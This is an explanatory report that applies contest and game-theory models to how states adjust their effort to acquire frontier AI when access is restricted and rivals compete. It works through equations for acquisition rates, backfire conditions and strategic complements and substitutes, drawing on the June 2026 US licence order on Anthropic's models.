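# Contests between states to acquire frontier AI: how effort responds to rivals and to access restrictions

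## What states compete for, and how access is restricted

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few companies in the United States and China produce them, and other states obtain the same capabilities by buying access to these models, copying or stealing them, or building their own. The governments that host the leading companies can restrict access. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can help explain how states respond to such restrictions and to one another. This section begins with a US order of June 2026.

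### The June 2026 licence requirement

On 9 June 2026 the US company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, after officials learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own staff. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. But it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans.

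Access came back in stages. In a letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not cover Fable 5, and that the approved partners were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide, but Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved US organisations pending talks on a wider group. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

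The order lasted 18 days, too short for any state to have built a substitute, so its larger effect may be on expectations. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries "dependent states", though to varying degrees. They argue that dependent states now know a producer can withdraw access within days, even from allies. Anthropic was not the only company involved, as the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

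A state that loses access to a capability might spend more on its own models, or it might decide that the goal is now too expensive and spend less. Its rivals might then speed up to protect their lead, or reduce their effort because the competitor has fallen behind. A model of the contest has to include both the state's response and its rivals' responses, because the restriction's final effect depends on both.

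Commentators have mostly predicted that states denied access will put more effort into acquiring frontier AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, expects a stronger push for "AI sovereignty" and heavier reliance on models that anyone can download. It points to a European Commission package on technological sovereignty and a British industrial coalition that plans to build a national frontier model. Both were announced close to the date of the order, but projects of that size take more than a few weeks to prepare, so they are weak evidence that the order caused them. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) warns that broad or unpredictable restrictions could push allies to build their own capacity or move closer to China. It also says that US dependence on foreign suppliers, such as the Dutch lithography company ASML,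 increases the pressure on Washington to reproduce their products at home.

### What counts as having the capability

States compete for AI capabilities more than for particular products, most clearly in cybersecurity. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a Chinese state-sponsored group, detected in September 2025, used Anthropic's coding agent for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Defenders want the same capabilities so they can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

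A state can therefore do without Fable 5 if it has something good enough for its purpose. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a study of whether developers should publish their models, Commey (2026) asks when an actor can first use an "adequate" substitute for a specified capability over a specified period. The answer can differ from task to task. A state that downloads Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer published it in July 2026, gets only some of the frontier cyber capability. In a British and American government test that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated network intrusion on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models. On a separate test of 41 harder tasks, it never achieved the most severe outcome, while the best closed models averaged about twenty such outcomes. In simple models of the contest between states, a state either has a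 capability or does not, so anyone who uses them has to name the task first.

The value of a capability also depends on who else has it. A state may gain more in years when it alone has the capability than in years when a rival has it too, and it may suffer a loss in years when only the rival has it. Because of these differences, one state's effort can depend on another's.

### Routes and restrictions

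A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most ways for states to obtain an AI capability involve training their own models, getting someone else's weights, or using a model that stays on its owner's computers (hosted access).

| Route | What happens | Restrictions that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Own development | A state or its companies train a model themselves. | Chips, know-how |
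| Purchase | Users pay for a foreign company's hosted model, directly or through an intermediary. | Hosted access |
| Distillation | A developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. | Hosted access |
| Theft | Someone takes weights or technical secrets without permission. | Security around weights and know-how |
| Open release | A developer publishes weights for anyone to download. | Weights, if the publisher is within reach; chips, for running the model |

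US restrictions have gradually moved along this list, from the inputs to the finished service. Chip controls limit the supply of the advanced processors needed to train and run a model. Know-how controls cover technical information and the people who have it, so foreign employees can fall under an export rule. Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) describes a January 2025 rule that covered both chips and related know-how. The same rule introduced controls on weights, which limit the transfer of the model itself. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, these applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations and exempted openly published models. The government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule before companies had to comply.

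Controls on hosted access limit who may use a model that never leaves its owner's data centre. The June 2026 order was new in this respect. Mayer Brown explains that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to grant the power the order relied on. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A state planning around US restrictions therefore has to guess both what the government wants and what the courts will allow.

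Open release is the hardest route to close from outside. US chip controls may delay a Chinese company's next model, as Commey observes, but they do not stop the company from publishing the weights of a finished one. According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, the Chinese company Zhipu released its open-weight model GLM 5.2 on 13 June, the day after the US order. Britain's AI Security Institute, whose figures Commey cites, found in July 2026 that the best open-weight systems performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed systems released four to seven months earlier. States still need chips to run such models. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it, so a free download may be of little use to a state without that hardware.

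### Acquisition rates and discounting

The acquisition rate, λ (lambda), combines all these routes into a single number. It is the chance per year that a state without the capability obtains it, and the expected wait is 1/λ years. In Commey's illustrative figures, defenders have a rate of 0.70, or an expected wait of about 1.43 years, and sophisticated adversaries have a rate of 0.95, or about 1.05 years.

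The rate λ applies continuously to whoever is still waiting, so the probability of success within the first year is lower than λ. With λ = 0.70, it is 1 − e^(−0.70), or about 50 per cent. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the same arithmetic to show that a 1 per cent monthly risk of disaster adds up to about 11 per cent over a year, rather than 12.

If the routes are independent, their rates add. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state has a yearly rate of 0.30 from foreign open releases, 0.20 from purchase and 0.20 from its own development, for a total of 0.70. If the state does not respond, a restriction that closes off purchase lowers the total to 0.50 and lengthens the expected wait from 1.43 years to 2. If it works harder and raises its development rate to 0.30, the total recovers to 0.60 and the expected wait is about 1.67 years. If it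 raises that rate above 0.40, it can expect to obtain the capability sooner than it would have without the restriction, which is called backfire. Backfire therefore requires the extra effort to add more to the total rate than the restriction removed.

The 0.30 from open releases belongs to the background rate, the part of the acquisition rate that requires no effort from the state. A state with a high background rate may have little reason to put much effort into increasing the rest.

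A constant rate is convenient but not very realistic. It implies that a state three years into a development programme is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. It also leaves out events that affect several states at once, such as an open release that supplies every state on the same day.

The discount rate, ρ (rho), measures how fast a future benefit loses value. A benefit that arrives t years from now is worth e^(−ρt) of the same benefit today. Commey assumes ρ = 0.35 per year, so a two-year wait removes about half of the value. Gan assumes 0.0025 per month for AI companies, or 0.03 per year, so the same wait removes only about 6 per cent. Neither rate was measured, but the choice of rate matters a great deal because delay is most of what a restriction can impose, and a state with a low discount rate loses much less from delay.

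### Best responses, equilibrium and moving first

Two cafés on the same street can illustrate the game theory. Each decides how many evening hours to open per week. Customers are limited, so each hour earns a café $30 minus $5 for every hour the two cafés open in total. If its rival stays closed, a café profits most by opening for three hours, which earns $45. If the rival opens for two hours, the café profits most by also opening for two. A player's best response is the choice that serves it best given what the other player does. In this example, it is three hours minus half the rival's hours.

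When both cafés open for two hours, each is making its best response to the other, so neither can gain by changing its hours alone. This is a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is not always the best outcome for the players. Here each café earns $20 a week, but each would earn $22.50 if they could agree to open for an hour and a half. Without an enforceable agreement, each would be tempted to stay open longer.

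In this example, longer hours at one café lead the other to cut back, which makes their hours strategic substitutes. Now suppose that regular customers switch permanently to whichever café stays open later. Longer hours at one then give the other a reason to extend its own, so the hours are strategic complements. The best response might become one hour plus half the rival's hours. The cafés would again settle at two hours each, so their opening times alone would not show whether the hours were substitutes or complements. The difference would become visible if, for example, the town limited one café to a single evening hour. The other would then extend to two and a half hours under substitutes and shorten to an hour and a half under complements.

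If a restriction lowers the target state's effort, its rival reduces its own effort when the two efforts are complements and increases it when they are substitutes. If the restriction raises the target's effort, the rival does the opposite in each case. In a separable model, neither state's best effort depends on the other's. In a coupled contest, each state's best effort depends on both its rival's effort and how tight the restrictions are.

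So far the cafés have chosen at the same time. Suppose instead that, in the original example with limited customers, one café signs a staff contract for three evening hours before the other decides. The second café's best response is now an hour and a half. The first earns $22.50 and the second $11.25. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist who studied markets with a leader and a follower. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) works through the same structure for two companies choosing how much to produce, and there too the leader sells and earns twice as much as the follower.

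The result depends on the contract. Once the second café has settled on an hour and a half, the first would prefer to cut its own hours to two and a quarter. If the second café had expected that cut, it would have chosen longer hours. Moving first helps only if the first mover can commit, meaning it cannot easily change its mind later.

Governments that set export rules move first, and other states choose their level of effort after seeing the rules. But the rules are often a weak commitment. The Commerce Department reversed the June order in 18 days and could bring it back, while a national programme to train frontier models takes years. A government planning such a programme would likely consider how often it will have access over the whole period, not just the rule in force on a given day.

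### Where the idea of a coupled contest comes from

Commey's paper proposes a coupled contest in its research agenda. The paper examines whom a developer delays by withholding a model. Withholding can delay ordinary defenders more than well-funded adversaries if the adversaries find substitutes faster. In the paper's model, the developer first commits to a release policy. Adversaries and defenders then each choose how much costly effort to put into obtaining a substitute, and more effort raises the rate at which they acquire one.

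Each actor's payoff depends only on its own access and costs, so the model is separable, and one can calculate each actor's effort without knowing the other's. This simplification is reasonable for comparing release policies but harder to defend for two rival states, because the benefit of a capability may depend on whether the other side has it. Commey acknowledges that actors in the model "do not contest scarce inputs, form coalitions, or learn from each other's acquisition". The agenda lists a "coupled acquisition contest" as an extension, in which each actor's effort would respond to the other's and to the intensity of restriction. It also leaves for later a Stackelberg version, in which the release policy anticipates these responses.

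As of November 2026, no model on the preprint server arXiv combined states' responses to rivals with their responses to access restrictions. Economists often publish elsewhere, so one may exist in a journal or working-paper series. The closest on arXiv is *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models a leading country and a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's ideas. In its example, the follower starts six months behind, draws 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader, and needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. Cutting either source of progress is a form of restriction and lengthens the catch-up time. But the follower's research follows a fixed path, so the follower does not increase its effort in response.

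Other papers model how effort responds to rivals, but not how it responds to access restrictions. In Gan's paper on prizes and shared hazard, three companies choose how much computing power to devote to research, and each choice depends on the others'. When one company slows to the pace that would be best for all three jointly, its rivals slow only part of the way. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms that share a risk of disaster set their speed of development in response to each other. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) is closer in subject, because it describes a nation that invests when a competitor threatens it and a competitor that may try to block the investment. However, its model is qualitative and shows which factors affect which others, but not how large either response would be.

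## Modelling one state's response to restriction

A contest between two states is easier to follow after seeing how one state behaves on its own. Commey's separable model is useful here because its equations can also describe a state that lacks a frontier capability and faces chip controls or a ban on hosted access.

### How the state chooses its effort

The state chooses its effort, e, once, at the start. This choice determines its acquisition rate for as long as it has to wait:

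λ = λ̄ + ke

Here λ̄ is the background rate and k is effort productivity, the amount that one unit of effort adds to that rate. If λ̄ is 0.2 per year and k is 1, a state that makes no effort waits five years on average, and one unit of effort cuts the average wait to ten months.

Having the capability is worth v per year to the state. If it had the capability from today onwards, the benefits would be worth v/ρ in today's terms, where ρ is the discount rate. A wait of T years multiplies this by exp(−ρT), the same discount factor as before in a notation that keeps e free for effort. Nobody knows T in advance, but with a constant acquisition rate the average of exp(−ρT) over all possible waits is λ/(λ + ρ). The expected value of access is therefore:

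vλ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Each increase in the rate is worth less than the one before. With ρ at 0.35, raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the value of access from 36 to 53 per cent of the value of immediate access. Raising the rate from 1.2 to 1.4 increases the value only from 77 to 80 per cent.

Effort costs the state ce²/2, so doubling effort quadruples the cost. This is a rough way to capture the fact that a government uses its best engineers and cheapest chips first. The parameter c sets how steeply the cost climbs. The state does best when a little more effort would cost exactly as much as it earns:

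ce = vk / (λ̄ + ke + ρ)²

The left side is the marginal cost of effort, meaning the cost per unit of a small increase, and the right side is the marginal benefit. A small increase in effort raises the acquisition rate in proportion to k, and each increase in the rate is worth v/(λ + ρ)² per unit, which shrinks as the rate rises.

Suppose v, k and c all equal 1, λ̄ is 0.2 and ρ is 0.35. These values are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, except for ρ, which is Commey's assumption. At zero effort, the marginal benefit is 3.31 and the marginal cost is zero, so the state should do more. At an effort of 1, the marginal benefit is 0.42 and the marginal cost is 1, so it should do less. Marginal benefit always falls as effort rises, and marginal cost always increases, so the two are equal at only one level of effort, 0.671, which is the state's best choice. At that effort, the acquisition rate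 is 0.871 and the expected wait is 1.15 years.

### What Commey finds

Commey uses the effort equation mainly to explain why acquisition rates differ between actors, and then takes the rates as given. Withholding an AI model gives sophisticated adversaries more discounted time with an equivalent capability than it gives defenders if, and only if, the adversaries' acquisition rate is higher. Commey calls this access inversion. With Commey's rates of 0.95 per year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, the adversaries' advantage is equivalent to about two months of immediate access. Commey also derives a substitution threshold for the case where harm rises in proportion to capability. If adversaries acquire substitutes faster than this threshold, publishing the weights is better for society than controlling access. The threshold is ρθ/(1 − θ), where ρ is the discount rate and θ is the yearly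 net loss from publishing if adversaries had no other route to the capability, divided by the yearly harm they would do with it. If θ is 0.75 and ρ is 0.35, the threshold is 1.05 per year. There may be no threshold, for example if casual misuse is so harmful that controlled access is better however fast adversaries acquire substitutes.

Commey's ranking of four release policies depends heavily on an illustrative calibration. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, controlled access ranked best in 7.7 per cent when the assumptions varied within narrow ranges and in 32.3 per cent when the ranges were wide. Commey lists six quantities as unmeasured, including the time that sophisticated actors need to find a substitute.

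### Four ways a restriction can act

Commey does not vary how tight the restriction is, but the effect of doing so can be worked out from the effort equation. A restriction can change the background rate, the productivity of effort, the cost of effort or the value of success.

**A lower background rate.** A restricting government might lower the background rate, λ̄, by improving security against leaks or persuading a company not to publish its weights. The target then works harder, because it is further from having the capability and each addition to its rate is worth more. But it never makes up the whole loss. If it did, the marginal benefit of effort would return to its original level while the marginal cost had risen, so the target would do better with less effort. For a small cut, the share it makes up is 2ke/(λ̄ + ρ + 3ke), which is always below two thirds. In the example, cutting λ̄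 from 0.2 to zero raises effort from 0.671 to 0.781 and lowers the acquisition rate from 0.871 to 0.781. The extra effort makes up 55 per cent of the loss.

Controls on chips and know-how reduce the productivity of effort, k. This discourages effort, but it also leaves the state further from success, which encourages effort. A small cut in k raises effort if ke is greater than λ̄ + ρ and lowers it if ke is smaller. The acquisition rate falls in both cases.

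In the example, ke starts at 0.671 and λ̄ + ρ is 0.55, so the first small cuts to k raise effort slightly, to a peak of 0.674 when k reaches about 0.82. Further cuts lower effort, and when k has halved, effort is 0.652 and the acquisition rate is 0.526. For a more patient state, with the discount rate of 0.03 that Gan assumes for AI companies, halving k raises effort from 0.853 to 0.973. In this model, halving k cannot raise effort by more than 26 per cent if nothing else changes.

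The chip industry offers some evidence that isolation makes effort less productive. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, found no country outside the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They think this explains why China has struggled to reach the frontier with policies similar to those of other Asian economies, which were US allies and had better access to foreign technology. Knowledge about AI models may spread more easily, since some developers publish model weights and technical reports.

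A restriction may instead force the state to buy chips through intermediaries at a premium. This makes effort more expensive (a higher c), so both effort and the acquisition rate fall. In the example, doubling c lowers effort to 0.475 and the acquisition rate to 0.675.

It is not always obvious whether a restriction has lowered k or raised c. Halving k and quadrupling c both produce an acquisition rate of 0.526, but effort is 0.652 when k is halved and 0.326 when c is quadrupled. A study that measured only effort could therefore reach quite different conclusions about two equally effective restrictions.

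**A more valuable prize.** If the restriction makes success more valuable to the state, v rises, and so do effort and the acquisition rate. Only this one of the four changes speeds up acquisition.

| Change from the starting values | Effort | Acquisition rate | Expected wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.671 | 0.871 | 1.15 |
| λ̄ falls from 0.2 to 0 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 1.28 |
| k halves | 0.652 | 0.526 | 1.90 |
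| c doubles | 0.475 | 0.675 | 1.48 |
| λ̄ falls to 0 and k halves | 0.842 | 0.421 | 2.38 |
| k halves and v quadruples | 1.342 | 0.871 | 1.15 |

Real restrictions will often combine several of these changes. When λ̄ falls to zero and k halves, effort rises by a quarter, but the acquisition rate still drops by more than half. A government that saw only its target's growing budget might wrongly conclude that the restriction had failed.

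The background rate also affects how much the other restrictions can achieve. In the British cyber tests that Commey cites, open-weight systems lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. If a state could use each open model on the day of its release, an average lag of six months would correspond to a background rate of about 2 per year. With λ̄ at 2 and the other starting values unchanged, the state's best effort is only 0.159. Halving k then lowers its acquisition rate by about 5 per cent, compared with 40 per cent when λ̄ is 0.2. The estimate of 2 per year is only a rough guide. Commey warns that the lag between releases differs from the time a particular actor needs to obtain a substitute, and a state without enough chips to run the open model would have a much lower background rate.

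### When restriction backfires

Multiplying both sides of the effort equation by k/c and rearranging gives:

ke(λ̄ + ke + ρ)² = vk²/c

The left side increases with ke, the part of the acquisition rate that comes from effort. With the background rate unchanged, the acquisition rate therefore rises only if vk²/c rises. A restriction that halves k cuts k² to a quarter, so it backfires only if it also makes the prize more than four times as valuable. If the restriction doubles c instead, it backfires only if the prize more than doubles in value.

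The condition is much easier to meet when the restriction affects only the background rate. In the example, removing the background rate of 0.2 would backfire if v rose by more than about 30 per cent. Better security against leaks may therefore be more likely to backfire than chip controls, if both raise the value of the prize by the same proportion.

Effort can increase a great deal without the restriction backfiring. If k halves and v triples, effort in the example rises by 74 per cent, but the acquisition rate falls from 0.871 to 0.784. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 2007 US rule increased research spending by affected Chinese firms by 49.1 per cent. A state that raised its effort by that much would still wait longer for frontier AI if each unit of effort had become more than a third less productive.

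The factor of four depends on the assumption that costs rise with the square of effort. If costs rose with the cube, the prize would have to become more than eight times as valuable to outweigh a halving of k. If they rose in direct proportion to effort, it would only have to more than double. With proportional costs, a state that was already making some effort would also raise its effort just enough to offset a cut in its background rate.

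Commey's assumption that the state pays for its effort only once, however long it takes to succeed, matters less. If the state paid every year until it succeeded, the backfire condition would still depend on vk²/c. But a fall in k, the productivity of effort, would then always reduce effort, whereas in Commey's model it can increase it.

### When the prize depends on the restriction

In Commey's model, the capability has the same value with or without a restriction. This assumption is hard to defend when the state can rent what it might otherwise build. An article in Network Law Review describes a common argument for industrial policy, that an industry which can buy cheaply on the market has little incentive to develop its own capabilities. A restriction on purchases restores that incentive.

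Suppose a model under the state's own control would be worth 1 per year, and renting a foreign one provides half that value. Building its own model then adds only 0.5 per year, and the state's acquisition rate is 0.675 per year. A ban on hosted access raises the added value to 1. If the ban does not affect the productivity or cost of effort, the acquisition rate rises to 0.871 and the expected wait for an independent model falls from 1.48 years to 1.15.

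The ban has backfired if the restricting government wanted to stop the state from having its own model. If the government wanted to stop the state from using the capability at all, the ban has succeeded for more than a year on average, because the state can no longer rent access and has not yet built its own model. The June 2026 licence requirement would have had both effects if it had lasted.

A ban that comes with chip controls is less likely to speed up independent development. If the controls halve k, development speeds up only if the prize more than quadruples, so rented access must have supplied more than three quarters of the capability's value. This seems plausible for ordinary commercial uses, but less so for military or intelligence work, where a government may never have trusted a foreign provider with its data.

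### Investments that outlast the restriction

The basic model also has no one-off investments. A national AI programme often starts with a large expense, such as a data centre or a training scheme for engineers, which makes later effort more productive. Suppose the state can pay 0.2 once to raise k from 1 to 1.5, with the other values as in the original example. Before any restriction, the investment would add 0.177 to the value of access minus the cost of effort. This is less than 0.2, so the state does not invest.

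If a restriction removes the background rate of 0.2 while the value of the prize stays the same, the gain from higher productivity rises to 0.231, which is enough to justify the investment. The acquisition rate rises from 0.871 to 1.088, and the expected wait falls from about 14 months to 11. The restriction backfires because the state obtains the capability sooner, although its spending leaves it worse off overall.

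This result holds only for a narrow range of investment costs, from 0.177 to 0.231. At a lower cost, the state would invest even without the restriction, and at a higher cost, it would not invest even with the restriction. The result also depends on what the restriction does. If it halves k, whether or not the state invests, the gain from investing is 0.180, so the state would not pay 0.2. Even if it did invest, its acquisition rate would reach only 0.705. In this example, an investment can more than make up for lost leaks and open releases, but not for a halving of productivity.

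*A Model of the Chip War* (Park 2021, unpublished) describes a related mechanism among companies. Japan restricted exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea in 2019, and Korean firms found new suppliers. In Park's model, one company supplies a vital input until its government bans sales to a foreign customer. The customer turns to a supplier with less advanced technology, and both pay once to upgrade the product and adapt the customer's factory to it. When the ban ends, the customer has already paid for the switch, so it will return only if the original supplier offers a low enough price. The original supplier earns less than before the ban, and its customers earn more. According to Park, the government can prevent this only by keeping every potential new supplier out.

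In Park's model, however, backfire means lost profits, which a government might accept in order to delay a military capability. The model also assumes that other suppliers are close enough to the frontier to be useful and that investments take effect immediately. Both assumptions fit industrial chemicals better than frontier AI training, although the spread of capable open-weight models has made the first more realistic for AI.

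Once a state has invested, lifting the restriction does not undo the effect. In the example, restoring the background rate would raise the acquisition rate further, to 1.172. A state may also invest just because it expects a restriction. The US government withdrew its 2025 rule on chips and model weights, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the legal authority for it remained. A government deciding whether to build a data centre might therefore plan for controls that do not yet exist.

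The effect of such investments also depends on how soon the important capabilities arrive. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a US research organisation, argues that if transformative AI takes a decade or more to emerge, rather than two or three years, China may become self-sufficient in chips before it arrives, which would make US controls counterproductive. Commey's model covers a single capability with a constant acquisition rate, so it cannot represent a restriction that delays the current generation of models and speeds up the next.

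### Learning

If the acquisition rate is constant, past effort brings a state no closer to success, a property economists call memorylessness. *An R&D Race with Knowledge Accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) drops this assumption and lets companies build up knowledge as they work. In that model, a company that is behind tries harder to catch up under some conditions. An earlier version, *An R&D Race with Learning and Forgetting*, also lets knowledge lose value over time.

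These ideas imply that restrictions could either increase a state's knowledge or reduce it. A ban on hosted access may push the state into research it would otherwise have skipped, and what it learns remains useful after the ban ends. But a state that loses contact with foreign researchers and suppliers may learn more slowly, and what it already knows will go out of date.

For chip manufacturing, Goldberg and colleagues estimate a learning rate of around 22 per cent, which conventionally means that unit costs fall by that share each time total past output doubles. At this rate, total past output has to grow about sevenfold to halve unit costs. If the productivity of effort rises as unit costs fall, a state whose productivity had been halved by a restriction would need a roughly sevenfold increase in experience to recover. For the restriction to backfire, the state would need still more, because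 it would also have learned something without the restriction. Goldberg and colleagues also found strong learning across borders, and note that firms can cut certain countries off from it.

States may also learn whether a project is possible at all. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi 1991), companies do not know how difficult their project is, so a rival's progress can encourage them as well as threaten them. Restricting access to a model does not hide the fact that someone has built it. A government that had doubted such a model was possible may now expect more from its own effort and increase it, even though the actual productivity of that effort has fallen.

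### Falling costs and more actors

So far the restriction has applied to one state, whose costs stayed the same unless it invested or learned. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a framework from the US research organisation RAND, considers many actors and costs that fall over time. Once someone has demonstrated a capability, others can usually reproduce it more cheaply as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Each actor compares the capability's value with the cost of acquiring it, so more actors find it worthwhile as the cost falls. This widens the gap between the number of actors who want the capability and the number the restricting governments will tolerate.

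A small invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Ten states value a capability at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and acquiring it costs 7.5, so three of them find it worthwhile. If the cost halves every year, seven do after one year and nine after two. A restriction that doubles the cost for everyone delays this sequence by one year, and one that quadruples the cost delays it by two. The number of interested states keeps growing in both cases.

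Commey's effort equation has no such entry decision, because the first bit of effort costs almost nothing and every state that values the capability makes some. Some states would stay out only if the model included a fixed cost of entry. Restriction would then change how many states take part as well as how hard they work. Sytsma finds that cost-raising tools such as export controls mainly influence actors who are close to deciding to acquire. These tools may have little effect on a rich state that values the capability highly, which is often the target of the restriction.

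Enforcement also grows with the number of participants, and a regime may eventually be unable to sustain it. According to Sytsma, a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Governments can prolong the delay that restriction provides by choosing enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. Sytsma recommends using that time to build safeguards and defences around the other inputs that turn an AI capability into harm, because those inputs may remain scarce after the models have spread.

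Falling costs can speed up a state's acquisition even while a restriction slows it, which can easily look like the restriction backfiring. Suppose that c halves every year in the original example, and that a restriction has halved k. A state that starts immediately has an acquisition rate of 0.526, and one that starts two years later under the same restriction has a rate of 0.871. Without the restriction, the later state would have had a rate of 1.44.

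This weakens a popular argument against chip controls. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, notes that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening controls, and suggests that the controls may have sped this up. It cites usage on OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models, where the share of Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. But usage depends on price as well as capability, and falling costs could have narrowed the gap with or without controls. To show that the controls backfired, one would have to estimate how quickly Chinese developers would have advanced with unrestricted access to American chips.

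## Adding the response to a rival's effort

In Commey's model, the capability is worth v a year regardless of who else has it. If the yearly payoff instead depends on who holds the capability, a state's best effort will usually depend on how fast its rival is moving.

### A yearly payoff that depends on both states

Neither state has the capability at the start, and state 1 receives nothing until one of them acquires it. State 1 receives a per year (the sole-holder gain) while only it has the capability, and b per year (the shared-holder gain) while both have it. It loses d per year (the left-behind loss) while only state 2 has it. State 2's values of a, b and d may differ from state 1's. As before, each state chooses its effort once, has a constant acquisition rate (λ1 or λ2), and keeps the capability after acquiring it. The two states' waiting times are independent.

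By time t, state 1 has acquired the capability with probability P1 = 1 − exp(−λ1t), and state 2 with probability P2 = 1 − exp(−λ2t). State 1's expected payoff at that time, per year, is:

aP1 − dP2 + (b + d − a)P1P2

The last term corrects the first two for the case where both have the capability, so that the total comes to b. Discounting this payoff and adding it up over all future dates gives its present value:

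a[1/ρ − 1/(ρ + λ1)] − d[1/ρ − 1/(ρ + λ2)] + (b + d − a)[1/ρ − 1/(ρ + λ1) − 1/(ρ + λ2) + 1/(ρ + λ1 + λ2)]

The marginal value of state 1's rate is the amount by which this total grows when λ1 rises slightly:

(b + d)/(ρ + λ1)² + (a − b − d)/(ρ + λ1 + λ2)²

State 1 does best when k times this marginal value equals ce, the marginal cost of effort. If a, b and d are positive, the marginal value falls as λ1 rises, so state 1 has exactly one best response to any rival.

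The rival's rate appears only in the second fraction, which gets closer to zero as λ2 rises. If a is greater than b + d, that fraction is positive, so a faster rival lowers the marginal value and state 1 works less, which makes the efforts strategic substitutes. If b + d is greater than a, the fraction is negative, so a faster rival raises the marginal value and state 1 works harder, which makes them strategic complements. If a equals b + d, the fraction is zero and the marginal value is a/(ρ + λ1)², as in the separable model with v equal to a.

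A state's gain from acquiring the capability depends on whether its rival already has it. The payoff rises from 0 to a for a state that acquires it first, and from −d to b, a gain of b + d, for a state that acquires it second. A faster rival makes state 1 more likely to be second, so its decision depends more on b + d and less on a. When ρ = 0.35, λ1 = 0.871 and λ2 = 1, state 1 behaves as if the capability were worth about 0.3a + 0.7(b + d).

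### When a faster rival makes a state work harder

The condition for complements, b + d > a, can be written as d > a − b. Here d is the yearly harm that the rival's acquisition does to a state without the capability, and a − b is the yearly harm it does to a state that already has it. Efforts are therefore complements when the capability protects its holder against the rival's version. This seems plausible for tools that find software flaws, because a state that has them can fix its own systems before an attacker strikes. Efforts are substitutes when the capability is valuable mainly because nobody else has it.

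Rivalry alone does not make one state's effort depend on the other's. Suppose the capability gives a state 1 per year in ordinary economic benefits, and the state also gains 3 per year while it is ahead and loses 3 per year while it is behind. Then a is 4, b is 1 and d is 3, so b + d equals a and neither state's effort responds to the other's. The same is true of a symmetric zero-sum contest, in which b is 0 and a equals d. The efforts become complements if the government minds being behind more than it values being ahead, for example if it loses 5 per year while behind instead of 3.

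In all these cases the rival's progress makes the state worse off. This does not imply that the state will increase its effort in response, though public discussion of AI races often assumes that it will.

The table gives state 1's best effort with the earlier starting values (k and c at 1, λ̄ at 0.2, ρ at 0.35) and a sole-holder gain of 1.

| Rival's acquisition rate | b + d = 0.5 (substitutes) | b + d = 1 (separable) | b + d = 1.5 (complements) |
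|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| 0.2 | 0.626 | 0.671 | 0.710 |
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.671 | 0.769 |
| No limit | 0.475 | 0.671 | 0.810 |

The response has a floor and a ceiling. However fast the rival is, the ceiling is the effort state 1 would choose if the prize were b + d. State 1 would also choose this effort if it could decide again on the day its rival succeeded.

State 1 responds to its rival's acquisition rate, not to its rival's effort. In the earlier example of a restriction that stopped all leaks and halved productivity, the target's effort rose but its rate fell from 0.871 to 0.421. If state 1 faces that target and its own b + d is 1.5, its best effort falls from 0.764 to 0.736. A government that watched only the target's budget would see spending rise and wrongly conclude that it should speed up.

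### Dividing a prize by effort

Economists have several standard models of contests, and each builds in its own response to a rival. The Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, is the simplest. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, e1/(e1 + e2). If the prize is worth V and effort costs 1 per unit, state 1's best response is:

e1 = √(Ve2) − e2

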